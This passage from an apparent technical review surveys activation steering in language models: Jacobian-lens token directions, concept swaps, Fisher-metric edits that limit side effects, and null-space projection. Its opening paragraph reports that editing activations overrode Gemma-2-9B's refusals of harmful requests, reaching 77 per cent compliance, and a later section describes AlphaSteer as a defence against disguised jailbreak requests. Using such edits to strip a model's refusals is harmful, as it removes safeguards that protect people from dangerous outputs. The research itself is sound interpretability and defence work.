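Editing only the last token position limited Skifstad and colleagues' attempts to override models' refusals of harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B stopped refusing but complied with only 14 per cent of the requests, and otherwise drifted off the question. Applying the same gains at every token position raised compliance to 77 per cent. Leakage through attention, which also limits the edits to "Miles Davis", may partly explain the difference.

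## Token directions from a Jacobian averaged over text

A-LQR reuses its Jacobians for every prompt, but computing an edit requires example texts that show the desired behavior. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, needs no such examples. It averages the Jacobian over ordinary text and uses the result to derive one direction for every token in the vocabulary.

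### One averaged gradient per token

Let J be this averaged Jacobian, from the activation h at a middle layer to the final activation at the same position or a later one. If uₜ is the unembedding row of token t, the token's J-lens vector is

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ.

Since uₜ is the same in every prompt, this equals the average gradient of the token's score across prompts, apart from the effect of the final normalization. The method never inverts J, so small singular values can't produce huge edits, but responses that cancel across prompts still disappear from the average.

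The average includes later positions because a model often computes information before it uses it, such as the instrument stored at "Davis". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), a public review that Anthropic requested, reports that versions of the lens limited to the next token score only slightly better than the logit lens.

To read an activation, multiply it by J, then apply the final normalization and the unembedding. This gives a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can form with non-negative weights.

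According to the review, a lens built from ten prompts works almost as well as one built from a thousand. The reviewer used only four prompts to build a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors.

### Where a pseudo-inverse comes in

The simplest edit adds a multiple of vₜ to the activation. Exchanging concept s for concept t takes more work, because one first has to find out how much of each the activation contains. Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [vₛ vₜ] and compute the coordinates

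c = V†h,

where V† is the pseudo-inverse of V. These are the amounts of vₛ and vₜ that together come closest to h. If σ(c) denotes the same two numbers in reverse order, the edited activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

The component of h orthogonal to the plane of the two vectors does not change. The calculation only requires inverting the 2 × 2 matrix VᵀV, since V† = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

For example, if vₛ = (1, 0, 0), vₜ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0.4, 5), then the rows of V† are (1, −0.75, 0) and (0, 1.25, 0), so c = (1.7, 0.5). The sum 1.7vₛ + 0.5vₜ = (2, 0.4, 0) is the part of h in the plane. Exchanging the coordinates removes 1.2 units of vₛ and adds 1.2 units of vₜ, which changes the activation by (−0.48, 0.96, 0). The edited activation is (1.52, 1.36, 5).

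Plain projections would count the overlap between the two vectors twice. The projections of h onto vₛ and vₜ are 2 and 1.52. The second exceeds the true coordinate of 0.5 by 1.02 because the 1.7 units of vₛ also point partly along vₜ. The two projections therefore add up to (2.91, 1.22, 0) instead of h, which is (2, 0.4, 0). If we exchanged the projections instead of the coordinates, the edit would have the right direction but only 40 per cent of the right length.

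Multiplying out the formula shows that the change is always

h′ − h = (cₛ − cₜ)(vₜ − vₛ).

A swap therefore steers along the difference between two lens vectors, with a strength that depends on how much more of s than of t the activation contains. The edit is small if the activation contains little of either, and it pushes towards s if the activation contains more of t than of s.

The two vectors here have the same length, so the swap is a reflection and leaves the length of the activation unchanged, however similar the vectors are. If their lengths differed, two nearly parallel vectors could produce a very large edit, because the inverse would be ill-conditioned.

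### What swaps change

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. In one experiment, they asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The model was about to answer "Soccer", but after they swapped the lens vectors for soccer and rugby at every position, it answered "Rugby". They repeated the test in 14 categories with target words that were outside the model's ten most probable answers. The swap moved the target into the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

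They then tried the same swap with ordinary concept vectors. Each vector was the average activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" a concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. But when they scaled all the edits to the same size, swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

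The definition of a lens vector almost guarantees this result. The test measures whether the model outputs a word, and lens vectors are the directions that raise the scores of words. A direction that barely overlaps with a word's lens vector should therefore have little effect on whether the model outputs that word.

The spider prompt is a better test because the model never has to output the word that the edit changes. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

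Such an edit might work only because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with swapping the two answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model's depth, which suggests that the later layers used the new animal to work out a new answer.

They also repeated the comparison of the two parts of a concept vector on 90 questions of this kind. The table shows both sets of results.

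| What the edit exchanged | Naming an item: target in top five | Unspoken step: target answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The experiment in the last row tests whether the remainder has an effect because later layers turn it back into the concept's lens direction. Holding the lens coordinates fixed prevents this, and doing so removed most of the effect.

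A single lens vector is less reliable when it is used for many different questions. For example, replacing France with China should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Most failures occurred when the activation contained little of the original concept, in which case the formula gives only a small edit. Doubling the edit fixed only some of these failures, so the edit's size can't be the whole explanation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers using directions that don't match the lens vectors of number tokens.

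Some uses of a concept don't depend on its lens direction. After a lens edit that made a swap from "Spanish" to "French", Sonnet 4.5 identified a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

The reviewer and two collaborators repeated several of these tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak positive effect on which item the model named. On factual questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the edits may have been promoting the answer directly. The reviewer suspects that these questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Swaps between languages worked, but tests on arithmetic and rhyme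 failed, possibly because of experimental error or because the model is weaker. Most of the evidence that swaps can redirect a model's reasoning therefore comes from Claude models.

### Adding lens vectors to other models

Simple steering with lens vectors works in many more models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested it on 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. They steered each model towards each of 300 words by adding that word's lens vector about halfway through the layers, at every position after the first 16. In 18 of the models, the chosen word ranked first among the candidates for at least 92 per cent of the words. The exception was Qwen3-8B, at 52 per cent, but editing it at a later layer raised this to 98.7 per cent.

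Because the lens averages its gradients, vₜ is well suited to being added at many positions. If we add the same small edit δ at every position, the average change in token t's score is proportional to vₜᵀδ. Among edits of a given length, one along vₜ therefore raises the score most on average.

The same approximation predicts side effects. Steering towards s should change the score of another word t in proportion to

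vₜᵀvₛ/‖vₛ‖.

Steering towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", because the lens vectors of "dog" and "puppy" overlap more. Murphy and Brostow compared these predictions with the measured changes in log-probability, after subtracting the average change for each steered word and each affected word. The average rank correlation was 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when they shuffled the words.

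This is a demanding test of a linear approximation because the edits were as large in norm as a typical activation. However, a rank correlation only shows that the predicted order of the changes was roughly right, so the predicted sizes could still be far off.

Lens vectors can also be used to edit a model's activations for images. Murphy and Brostow gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that accepts both text and pictures, a picture made of two dog photos side by side. They subtracted the lens vector for "dog" from the one for a new object, such as "elephant", and added the result to the activations for one half of the picture. In every test, the model reported the new object in that half only.

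*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters. The team had trained a small adapter that turns pictures into vectors the model can process like words. For photos of dogs, they added the lens vector for "cat", scaled to a fifth of the typical activation length, at the positions covering the dog. The score for "cat" rose above the score for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 cases.

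Three other directions of the same length succeeded at most once each: a random direction, the unembedding row for "cat", and the average activation for cats minus that for dogs. The failure of the unembedding row shows that the averaged Jacobian is essential here. Adding the lens vector to the words of the question instead of the picture never worked.

The same procedure failed on three smaller Qwen3 models with adapters. No edit strength changed more than one of 12 answers, although the models named the animals correctly without an edit. Lee and colleagues describe these as directions that can be used to read a concept but not to write it. The evidence for this is thin, since the lens also read the pictures poorly in these models. In the two larger ones, it distinguished dogs from cats only weakly, and less so in deeper layers. In the smallest, it distinguished them only in the last layers.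 The problem probably isn't specific to Qwen3, since Murphy and Brostow could steer Qwen3-8B on text. It may have more to do with how these systems use image positions, or with the lens, which Lee and colleagues averaged over only 23 images.

### Why reading and writing can need different directions

A swap already uses separate directions for reading and writing. In the worked example, it reads the amount of s with (1, −0.75, 0), the first row of V†, but writes s by adding multiples of vₛ = (1, 0, 0). The −0.75 keeps t from affecting the reading. Writing requires no such correction because adding vₛ leaves the coordinate of t unchanged.

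The two directions can also differ because text about a concept may change one part of an activation while the model's ability to name the concept depends on another. Suppose texts about mathematical rings shift an activation by (3, 0.1) on average, while the score of the word "ring" has the gradient (0, 1). The first direction is good for detecting texts about rings, but its cosine with the gradient is only 0.03, so an edit along it would have to be about 30 times as long as one along the gradient to raise the word's score by the same amount.

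Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found gaps of this kind in two DeepSeek models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The reading vector for a concept was the average activation at the end of texts about it, minus the average over all the concepts. The writing vector was the lens vector of the concept's name, computed from a Jacobian averaged over BBC news articles. Gangloff added each vector to the activations while the models processed fixed texts, and ranked every token by how much its log-probability rose.

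With the writing vector, the name's median rank was 1 for both emotions and mathematical concepts. The reading vector did much worse, as the table shows. The ranges cover two edit strengths.

| | Emotions | Mathematical concepts named by common words | Other mathematical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between reading and writing vectors, 7B model | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average cosine, 32B model | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
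| Median rank of the name with the reading vector, 7B model | 46–60 | 160–200 | 1,500–3,800 |
| Median rank, 32B model | 20–40 | 1,900–3,700 | 16,000–29,000 |

Even the cosines for emotions are small, but two unrelated directions in these models typically have a cosine of only about 0.015. The cosines for mathematical concepts are 0.01 to 0.02, so the reading vector needs 50 to 100 times the strength of the writing vector to promote the concept's name equally, and the text becomes incoherent at much lower strengths. Among 48 mathematical concepts, those with larger cosines tended to have better ranks, as the linear approximation predicts (the correlations were −0.75 and −0.85 in the two models).

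Gangloff suggests that emotions and mathematics differ because of the words likely to come next. A text's emotional tone affects many of its words, so an activation that reflects the tone also influences what the model writes. In a mathematical text, the next word is more often a connecting word such as "therefore", which doesn't depend on the mathematical concept.

However, raising the probability of a concept's name is a narrow definition of writing the concept. A text can be about algebraic rings without containing the word "ring", which also appears in texts about jewelry. A lens vector is the best first-order direction for producing the name on average, but not necessarily for producing a good explanation of the concept.

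Errors in a direction also do more harm when editing activations than when reading them, as the review argues. A lens vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the direction the model uses for a concept can still place that concept near the top of a list. But removing the activation's component along the lens vector removes only 36 per cent of the concept. Removing all of it would require subtracting 1.67 units of the lens vector for each unit of the concept, which would add an unrelated component of 1.33 units.

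A more basic reason to be careful about using a gradient as an edit is that it determines the steepest edit only once we have chosen how to measure length. Suppose we doubled the first entry of every activation and halved the weights that multiply it. The model would behave the same. An edit with the same effect as before would now have a first entry twice as large, but the gradient's first entry would be half as large.

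Ordinary length is a reasonable measure of an edit's size in transformers. Murphy and Brostow point out that each layer normalizes an activation before using it, which fixes the relative scale of the entries. Apart from shifts that don't affect the lens vectors, only rotating the residual stream or rescaling it uniformly leaves the model's behavior unchanged, and neither changes the angles between lens vectors. However, the shortest edit may not be the one that disturbs the model's output least.

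### Concepts without a token

Each lens vector corresponds to a single token, but many concepts have names longer than one token. For "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, the lens lists "prompt" and "injection" without indicating that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues expect that this explains some of their failed swaps, since the model may represent a concept along a direction that no single token matches. They have begun to extend the method to phrases.

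The limit matters most for edits to specialized facts. Only 15 of the 136 mathematical concepts in Gangloff's comparison have single-token names. For the others, Gangloff used the first token, so the writing vector for "metric space" is the one for "metric". Multi-token names don't explain the gap between mathematics and emotions, though. In a test of the 32B model with only single-token names, the reading vector had its highest cosine with the right name out of 12 in 78 per cent of cases for emotions and 28 per cent for mathematics.

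The tokenizer also affects which concepts have a vector. Qwen's vocabulary contains single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and the reviewer and collaborators noticed that these tokens appear in the lens when a sentence is ambiguous. Given the remark "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognizes the pun. After they subtracted the vectors for these tokens at several positions, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Subtracting them at one position did not have this effect, and merely removing the activation's components along them had little effect. A model whose vocabulary lacks such tokens might represent the same idea, but the standard lens would have no direction for editing it.

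## Effects on unrelated outputs

An edit that turns "trumpet" into "guitar" can also change the probabilities of words unrelated to instruments. Choosing the shortest edit does not prevent this. It minimizes the change in the activation, but the change in the model's predictions also depends on the edit's direction, because the later layers amplify some directions far more than others. A long edit along directions that have little effect on the output can therefore change the predictions less than a short edit along a direction that these layers amplify.

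### Measuring the disturbance

The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives token y the probability p(y) before the edit and p′(y) after it,

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the edit changes nothing. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

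This total includes the intended change. To calculate off-target KL divergence, which excludes that change, one removes the tokens that the edit is meant to affect, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and computes the divergence between the rescaled distributions before and after the edit.

Suppose a model gives "run" a probability of 40 per cent, "runs" 10, "to" 30 and "and" 20, and the aim is to make "runs" four times as likely as "run". An edit that changes these to 10, 40, 30 and 20 has an off-target divergence of zero. Another edit might reach the same four-to-one ratio with 8, 32, 45 and 15, but it shifts the ratio of "to" to "and" from 60:40 to 75:25, which is an off-target divergence of 0.054 nats.

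Because of the rescaling, the off-target divergence misses damage that shifts probability from the two verb forms to other words. If the probabilities become 4, 16, 48 and 32 percent, the balance between "to" and "and" is still 60:40, so the divergence is zero even though the two verb forms have lost more than half of their combined probability.

### Predicting it from the Jacobian

Let λ be the vector that the unembedding multiplies, which is the final activation after normalization, and let w_y be the unembedding row of token y. The softmax function gives

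log p(y) = w_yᵀλ − A(λ), with A(λ) = log Σ exp(w_yᵀλ).

Putting this into the definition of the divergence, for a change from λ to λ + Δ, gives

KL = A(λ + Δ) − A(λ) − w̄ᵀΔ,

where w̄ is the average unembedding row, weighted by the current probabilities. This average is also the gradient of A, so the first-order terms cancel. For a small change, what remains is

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ.

H, the matrix of second derivatives of A, equals the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows under the current prediction. Statisticians call it the Fisher information.

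With only two tokens, of probabilities p and 1 − p, the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions is approximately ½p(1 − p)s², where s is the small change in the gap between the tokens' scores. A change of 0.2 in the gap produces a divergence of about 0.005 nats when the tokens are equally likely, but only about 0.0002 nats when one has a probability of 99 per cent, because the same change then shifts the probabilities much less.

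An edit δ at an earlier layer changes λ by about Jδ. Its cost is therefore

KL ≈ ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

G is called the pullback Fisher metric because the Jacobian carries the output's measure of distance back to the edited layer. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared this prediction with the measured divergence for small edits in 99 cases from 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With no fitted constant, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

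### The least disruptive edit

Now let q be the gradient of a concept's score at the edited layer, and let ρ be the wanted change in that score. The least disruptive edit minimizes ½δᵀGδ subject to qᵀδ = ρ. A Lagrange multiplier ν gives Gδ = νq, and the constraint then fixes ν, so that

δ = ρG†q/(qᵀG†q),

where G† is the pseudo-inverse of G. The predicted cost is ρ²/(2qᵀG†q). If G is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the gradient step.

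For example, suppose an activation has two entries, with q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1, and G is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, so the output is far more sensitive to the first entry. The shortest edit is (0.5, 0.5), which is predicted to change the output by 0.126 nats. The new formula gives (0.01, 0.99), which is 40 per cent longer but is predicted to change the output by only 0.005 nats, because almost all of the wanted change comes from the entry that hardly affects anything else.

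How much less the best edit affects unrelated outputs than the gradient step does depends on the condition number κ of G and on how the gradient q is spread over the principal directions of G. The gradient step's effect, as measured by G, is at most (κ + 1)²/4κ times that of the best edit. In this example κ is 100, which gives a limit of about 25, and the gradient step reaches it. If q pointed along only one principal direction, the two rules would give the same edit.

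This formula minimizes the total change in the prediction, including the intended part. *FishBack* proves that the same edit also minimizes unintended change, to second order, under a condition on the concept. For verb form, the condition is that which verb the model predicts is independent of which form it takes, so the odds of "runs" against "run" equal those of "builds" against "build", and likewise for every other pair. The concept's score then determines the size of the intended change, so among edits that reach the same score, the one with the least total change also has the least unintended change. Real models satisfy this condition only approximately.

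### Changing the coordinates

Rescaling one entry of every activation changes the direction of a gradient step, even if the model's behavior stays the same. More generally, suppose we replace each activation h by Ch, where C is any invertible matrix, and adjust the later weights to compensate. An edit δ must then become Cδ to have the same effect. But the gradient q becomes C⁻ᵀq, so a gradient step in the new coordinates is usually a different edit.

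The pullback metric becomes C⁻ᵀGC⁻¹. If G is invertible, multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the new gradient gives

(CG⁻¹Cᵀ)(C⁻ᵀq) = CG⁻¹q,

which is the old solution written in the new coordinates. The rule survives because it measures an edit by its effect on the output, and that effect does not depend on how we write activations down.

Damping weakens this guarantee because replacing G by G + αI reintroduces ordinary length, which depends on the coordinates. Picozzi therefore writes the damped matrix as G + αR, where R is a reference matrix that must be transformed along with G when the coordinates change. In a test on 12 prompts, transforming R reproduced the original edit with a relative error below 10⁻¹². Resetting R to the identity after the change of coordinates gave a median relative error of 1.23, so the error was typically larger than the edit itself. Picozzi's edits use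 the identity for R in the model's original coordinates.

### Three verb forms

*FishBack* (May 2026) tests the rule on three changes of verb form ("run" to "runs", "running" or "ran") across many verbs. It uses GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, and Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096. The prompts are pieces of web text that stop just before a verb. For each prompt, the model's three most probable next tokens all had to be on the paper's list of verb forms, with a combined probability of at least 70 per cent.

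Methods that make a smaller intended change will also disturb unrelated outputs less, so the comparison holds the intended change fixed. It measures that change by the concept probability, which is the new verb forms' share of the total probability of all the listed forms. Each method had to raise this share to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Step sizes were tuned separately for each method, and a search between steps found the point where the method reached each target exactly. The off-target divergence was measured at that point.

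On GPT-2 Small, where the exact calculation is feasible, G was extremely uneven. Its condition number ranged from about 5 × 10⁷ at layer 11 to nearly 10⁸ at layer 3. Its effective rank, a count of the directions that carry most of a matrix's weight, was 131 at layer 11 and 18 at layer 3. The unevenness can build up towards earlier layers because each layer's Jacobian enters G twice, so a layer with a condition number of 2 can multiply G's condition number by four.

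Such a matrix needs damping, and *FishBack* sets α to the median positive eigenvalue. Even then, the solution can be almost perpendicular to the gradient, so reaching the target would take impractically long steps. The edits in the experiments therefore keep the part of the solution perpendicular to the gradient but replace the part along it with a fixed component. In an edit of length one, this component is 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the two larger models.

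Contrary to its purpose, this adjustment slowed progress towards the target on the larger models compared with the unadjusted formula. It fixed the cosine with the gradient at 0.5, whereas the unadjusted solutions there had median cosines of 0.68 to 0.87. On GPT-2 Small, where the median cosine was only 0.13 at layer 3, the adjustment made progress faster.

For the two larger models, *FishBack* uses only the 1,000 most probable tokens and the 50 leading directions of G. It computes the Jacobian once, at the unedited activation, and keeps it fixed for all 30 steps while updating H and the gradient. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave worse results, which *FishBack* attributes to noise in the new estimates. Within the 50 directions, the effective rank was between 3 and 6.

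The table gives the median of each method's off-target divergence divided by *FishBack*'s, so values above 1 favor *FishBack*. For the two larger models, it covers only the early and middle layers.

| Compared method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between a single pair of prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
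| Inference-Time Intervention, based on probes of attention heads | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT, a trained edit | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery, a fitted affine map | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Gradient direction (G replaced by the identity) | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the other methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The comparison with the gradient direction best isolates the effect of inverting G. The five other baselines differ from *FishBack* in both where their directions come from and how they measure length. The gradient version starts from the same gradient, uses the same procedure for steps and targets, and leaves out only the perpendicular component that comes from inverting G. It disturbed the output more than *FishBack* in 80 per cent of cases on GPT-2 Small, 70 per cent on Llama-3-8B and 87 per cent on Qwen3-8B. Inverting G therefore reduces side effects,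 though the median ratio of 1.30 is far below what a condition number of 10⁷ would allow.

The margin is also narrower when *FishBack* is compared with whichever baseline did best in each case. No one could use this composite baseline in practice, because choosing the best method requires measuring all of them first. Still, in about a third of cases, at least one existing method disturbed the output less than *FishBack* did.

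Off-target divergence doesn't show how much probability the edits moved from the listed verb forms to other words. *FishBack* argues that the measure still captures most of the unintended change when the verb forms have only a small share of the probability, and says that this was true of the test prompts. But its rule for selecting prompts required the verb forms to have at least 70 per cent of the probability before the edit. The reported ratios therefore describe only how the edits redistributed the remaining 30 per cent or less.

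### Missing targets and late layers

Each comparison includes only cases in which both methods reached all four targets, which excludes many cases. Adding the difference between a single pair of prompts reached only 13 per cent of the targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so its ratio describes only the minority of cases in which it worked.

On Qwen3-8B, *FishBack* reached 68 to 75 per cent of the targets, depending on the layer, while the gradient version reached only 23 to 36 per cent. The median of 2.45 comes from 165 of the 600 cases at the two layers. *FishBack* attributes the difference to the gradient version advancing too slowly. But the gradient is by definition the direction in which the score rises fastest for a small step. If the gradient version falls behind over 30 steps, the cause must be the model's curvature or the stepping procedure, and the quadratic cost describes neither.

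*FishBack*'s advantage over other methods almost vanished about three quarters of the way through the two larger models. In Qwen3-8B, the advantage was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons (six alternatives on three verb forms) at the middle layer, but in only two at the late layer. In Llama-3-8B, the number fell from ten to one. The advantage did not decline this way in GPT-2 Small, where all 18 comparisons were significant at layer 11.

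According to *FishBack*, there is less to gain at the late layers because G is more even there. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B, where G's condition number fell from 18,000 at the middle layer to 2,900 at the late one. It fits Llama-3-8B poorly, because the advantage disappeared at the late layer even though the condition number barely changed, from 4,000 to 3,900. With a condition number of 3,900, the gradient step could in principle still disturb unrelated outputs almost a thousand times as much as the best edit.

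The gradient's orientation relative to G may matter more. At the late layers, the saving in individual cases correlated with how much of the concept's direction fell in sensitive parts of the output (0.50 on Llama-3-8B and 0.62 on Qwen3-8B). At the early layers, the correlations were close to zero.

All three concepts are changes of verb form. *FishBack* argues that adding more could not affect its main result, since the inverse is never worse under the quadratic approximation. That is true of the theorem, but how much better the inverse is depends on the gradient, which may point in a quite different direction for honesty or politeness than for the past tense.

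### Predicting the saving in advance

Picozzi (September 2026) uses smaller models and covers a wider range of objectives. Each is the log-odds of one continuation against another, such as a true statement about a capital city against a false one. The edit is a multiple of (G + αI)⁻¹q, and no fixed share of it lies along the gradient.

The theory predicts how much more a gradient step should disturb the output than this edit. For any direction u, the cost per unit of squared change in the objective is

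uᵀGu/(qᵀu)².

The predicted ratio is the value for the gradient divided by the value for the damped solution, so it can be computed before making an edit. Picozzi compared it with 3,515 measurements on 11 models, at three depths and three edit sizes. The measured ratio was typically 0.967 times the predicted one. It fell further below the prediction as the edits grew, averaging 0.918 times the prediction across models for the smallest edits, 0.860 for the middle ones and 0.755 for the largest.

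The damped solution kept its advantage over the gradient when the edit was made in many small steps. On 216 prompts, Picozzi recomputed both directions after each step until the objective had changed by up to 0.4 nats. The total divergence between successive outputs was 11 to 127 times as large for the gradient as for the damped solution. These ratios are much larger than those in *FishBack*, but the experiments differ. A change of 0.4 nats moves a probability from 50 to only 60 per cent, whereas *FishBack* pushes the concept probability up to 90. Picozzi's total also includes the intended change and covers the whole path, while *FishBack* compares the start with the end.

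In a test on facts, Picozzi used much larger changes, computing one edit in GPT-2 for each of 30 counterfactual statements. Each edit raised the log-odds of the new answer by 5. The gradient version produced 10.6 times as much divergence among the other tokens as the version computed by inversion.

### Edits for prompts not yet seen

A matrix G computed for one prompt describes side effects on that prompt only. To make an edit that is safe to reuse, Picozzi averages G over a set of reference prompts on which the model's behavior should stay the same. The gradient comes from separate donor prompts, on which the behavior should change.

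An averaged Jacobian loses directions whose effects cancel across prompts, but an averaged G keeps them because it depends on the square of each response. For responses of 1 and −0.8, the average square is 0.82, so the direction still counts as sensitive.

Picozzi tried this on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using four donor prompts and four reference prompts. The two objectives were to make the models prefer true statements about capital cities and to make them less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with the user's beliefs. Picozzi then applied the edits unchanged to eight new prompts per objective. The edits moved the average log-odds in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and target size.

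Picozzi measured side effects along whole continuations of the reference prompts. They were about three to six times as large with the gradient direction. They were also at least twice as large when G came from the donor prompts instead, so their size depends heavily on which prompts are averaged. But the continuations belonged to the same four prompts used to compute the metric, so the test doesn't show how well the edit preserves behavior on other prompts. The largest targeted change was also only 0.2 nats, which moves a probability from 50 to 55 per cent.

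### Steering at the output layer

At the last layer, the Jacobian is the identity, so G equals H. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) worked out this case in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* before *FishBack* extended it to earlier layers. They start from a linear probe β, a vector whose dot product with the activation indicates whether a concept is present. Researchers commonly add β to the activation. Park and colleagues object that β is a rule for reading activations and isn't guaranteed to be a good direction to move them in.

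Their alternative describes a prediction by its average unembedding row w̄ instead of by λ. Among activations with a given probe score, the one whose output diverges least from the original has the average row w̄ + cβ, for some number c. This holds exactly for changes of any size, unlike the formula with G. If the prediction splits into independent choices, as described above, the same activation also preserves unrelated predictions best.

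The method follows this path by repeatedly solving Hδ = εβ for a small step. Damping is essential. Suppose the aim is to go from male to female words, but the model gives almost all its probability to "father" and "uncle". H then contains only the difference between these two words, so no small step produces the wanted change. The damped step first spreads the probability over more words, and the system becomes solvable once "mother" has a noticeable share.

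Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B. For a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", they steered from plain verbs towards third-person forms. Adding the probe vector gave considerable probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way, while their method moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". They also tested it on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with pictures. When they steered from cats to dogs, simple addition made a picture containing both animals the top match partway through. Their method avoided this.

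Their measurements include the total probability of the word pairs, which reveals leakage that off-target divergence misses. Simple addition sometimes kept this total steady, especially when β was a difference between mean final activations. In those cases it also preserved the off-target distribution well, though the ranking of unrelated words could still change considerably.

*FishBack* also tested using H directly at earlier layers, without the Jacobian but with the same gradient and calibration. H caused more off-target divergence than G at every layer of GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, with median ratios from 1.35 to 3.56. On the two larger models, it also reached only 13 to 37 per cent of the targets. There were too few results on Llama-3-8B to draw a conclusion. H describes which changes matter in the final activation, and an edit at an earlier layer passes through many transformations before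 reaching it.

### Protecting chosen outputs or prompts

Instead of making side effects costly, one can forbid them. Let K be the Jacobian of the outputs to protect, and require Kδ = 0. The shortest edit that satisfies this and changes the target score by ρ is

δ = ρPq/(qᵀPq), with P = I − K⁺K.

The matrix P removes every component that would affect a protected output. In the earlier example, where score A has the gradient (1, 0) and score B has the gradient (0.8, 0.6), P turns A's gradient into (0.36, −0.48). Rescaling this gives (1, −1.33), the edit that raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged.

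This works only for a limited list of outputs. As the list grows, Pq shrinks and the edit gets longer. If q is a linear combination of the protected gradients, no edit satisfies the constraints. The pullback metric avoids this problem by allowing small changes to all outputs and penalizing them according to their effect on the prediction.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) protects prompts instead of outputs. It aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, including ones disguised to get past its safeguards, without refusing harmless ones. A fixed steering vector pushes every prompt towards refusal, so *AlphaSteer* uses a matrix M to compute the edit from the activation h, as h ← h + cMh, where c is a strength. M should map activations from harmless prompts to zero and those from harmful prompts to a refusal vector r.

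To find M, *AlphaSteer* collects activations at the last token of many harmless prompts and identifies the directions in which these activations have no component. It restricts M's input to those directions, then fits M to harmful prompts by damped least squares. The edit is therefore close to zero on harmless prompts like those sampled, whatever its strength. The paper reports more refusals of disguised harmful requests than with earlier steering methods, with general abilities largely intact. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same projection to models that also accept images.

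Neither method requires a Jacobian, because an edit of zero has no side effects at any later layer. This protection is stronger than one based on derivatives, as long as the edit is close to zero. With more prompts than dimensions, the sampled activations will usually have some component in every direction, so in practice one has to treat small components as zero. When the edit does act, neither method limits what else changes in the answer.

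### What a small divergence can miss

Most of these measurements concern the next token, but users read whole answers. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) study diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text together over many steps. They point out that the divergence for a complete text is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, and they find that steering equally at every step lowers the quality of the text. In an ordinary language model, the sum is over tokens, so an edit that adds 0.01 nats of divergence per token, an excellent result in a next-token test, adds 5 nats over 500 tokens.

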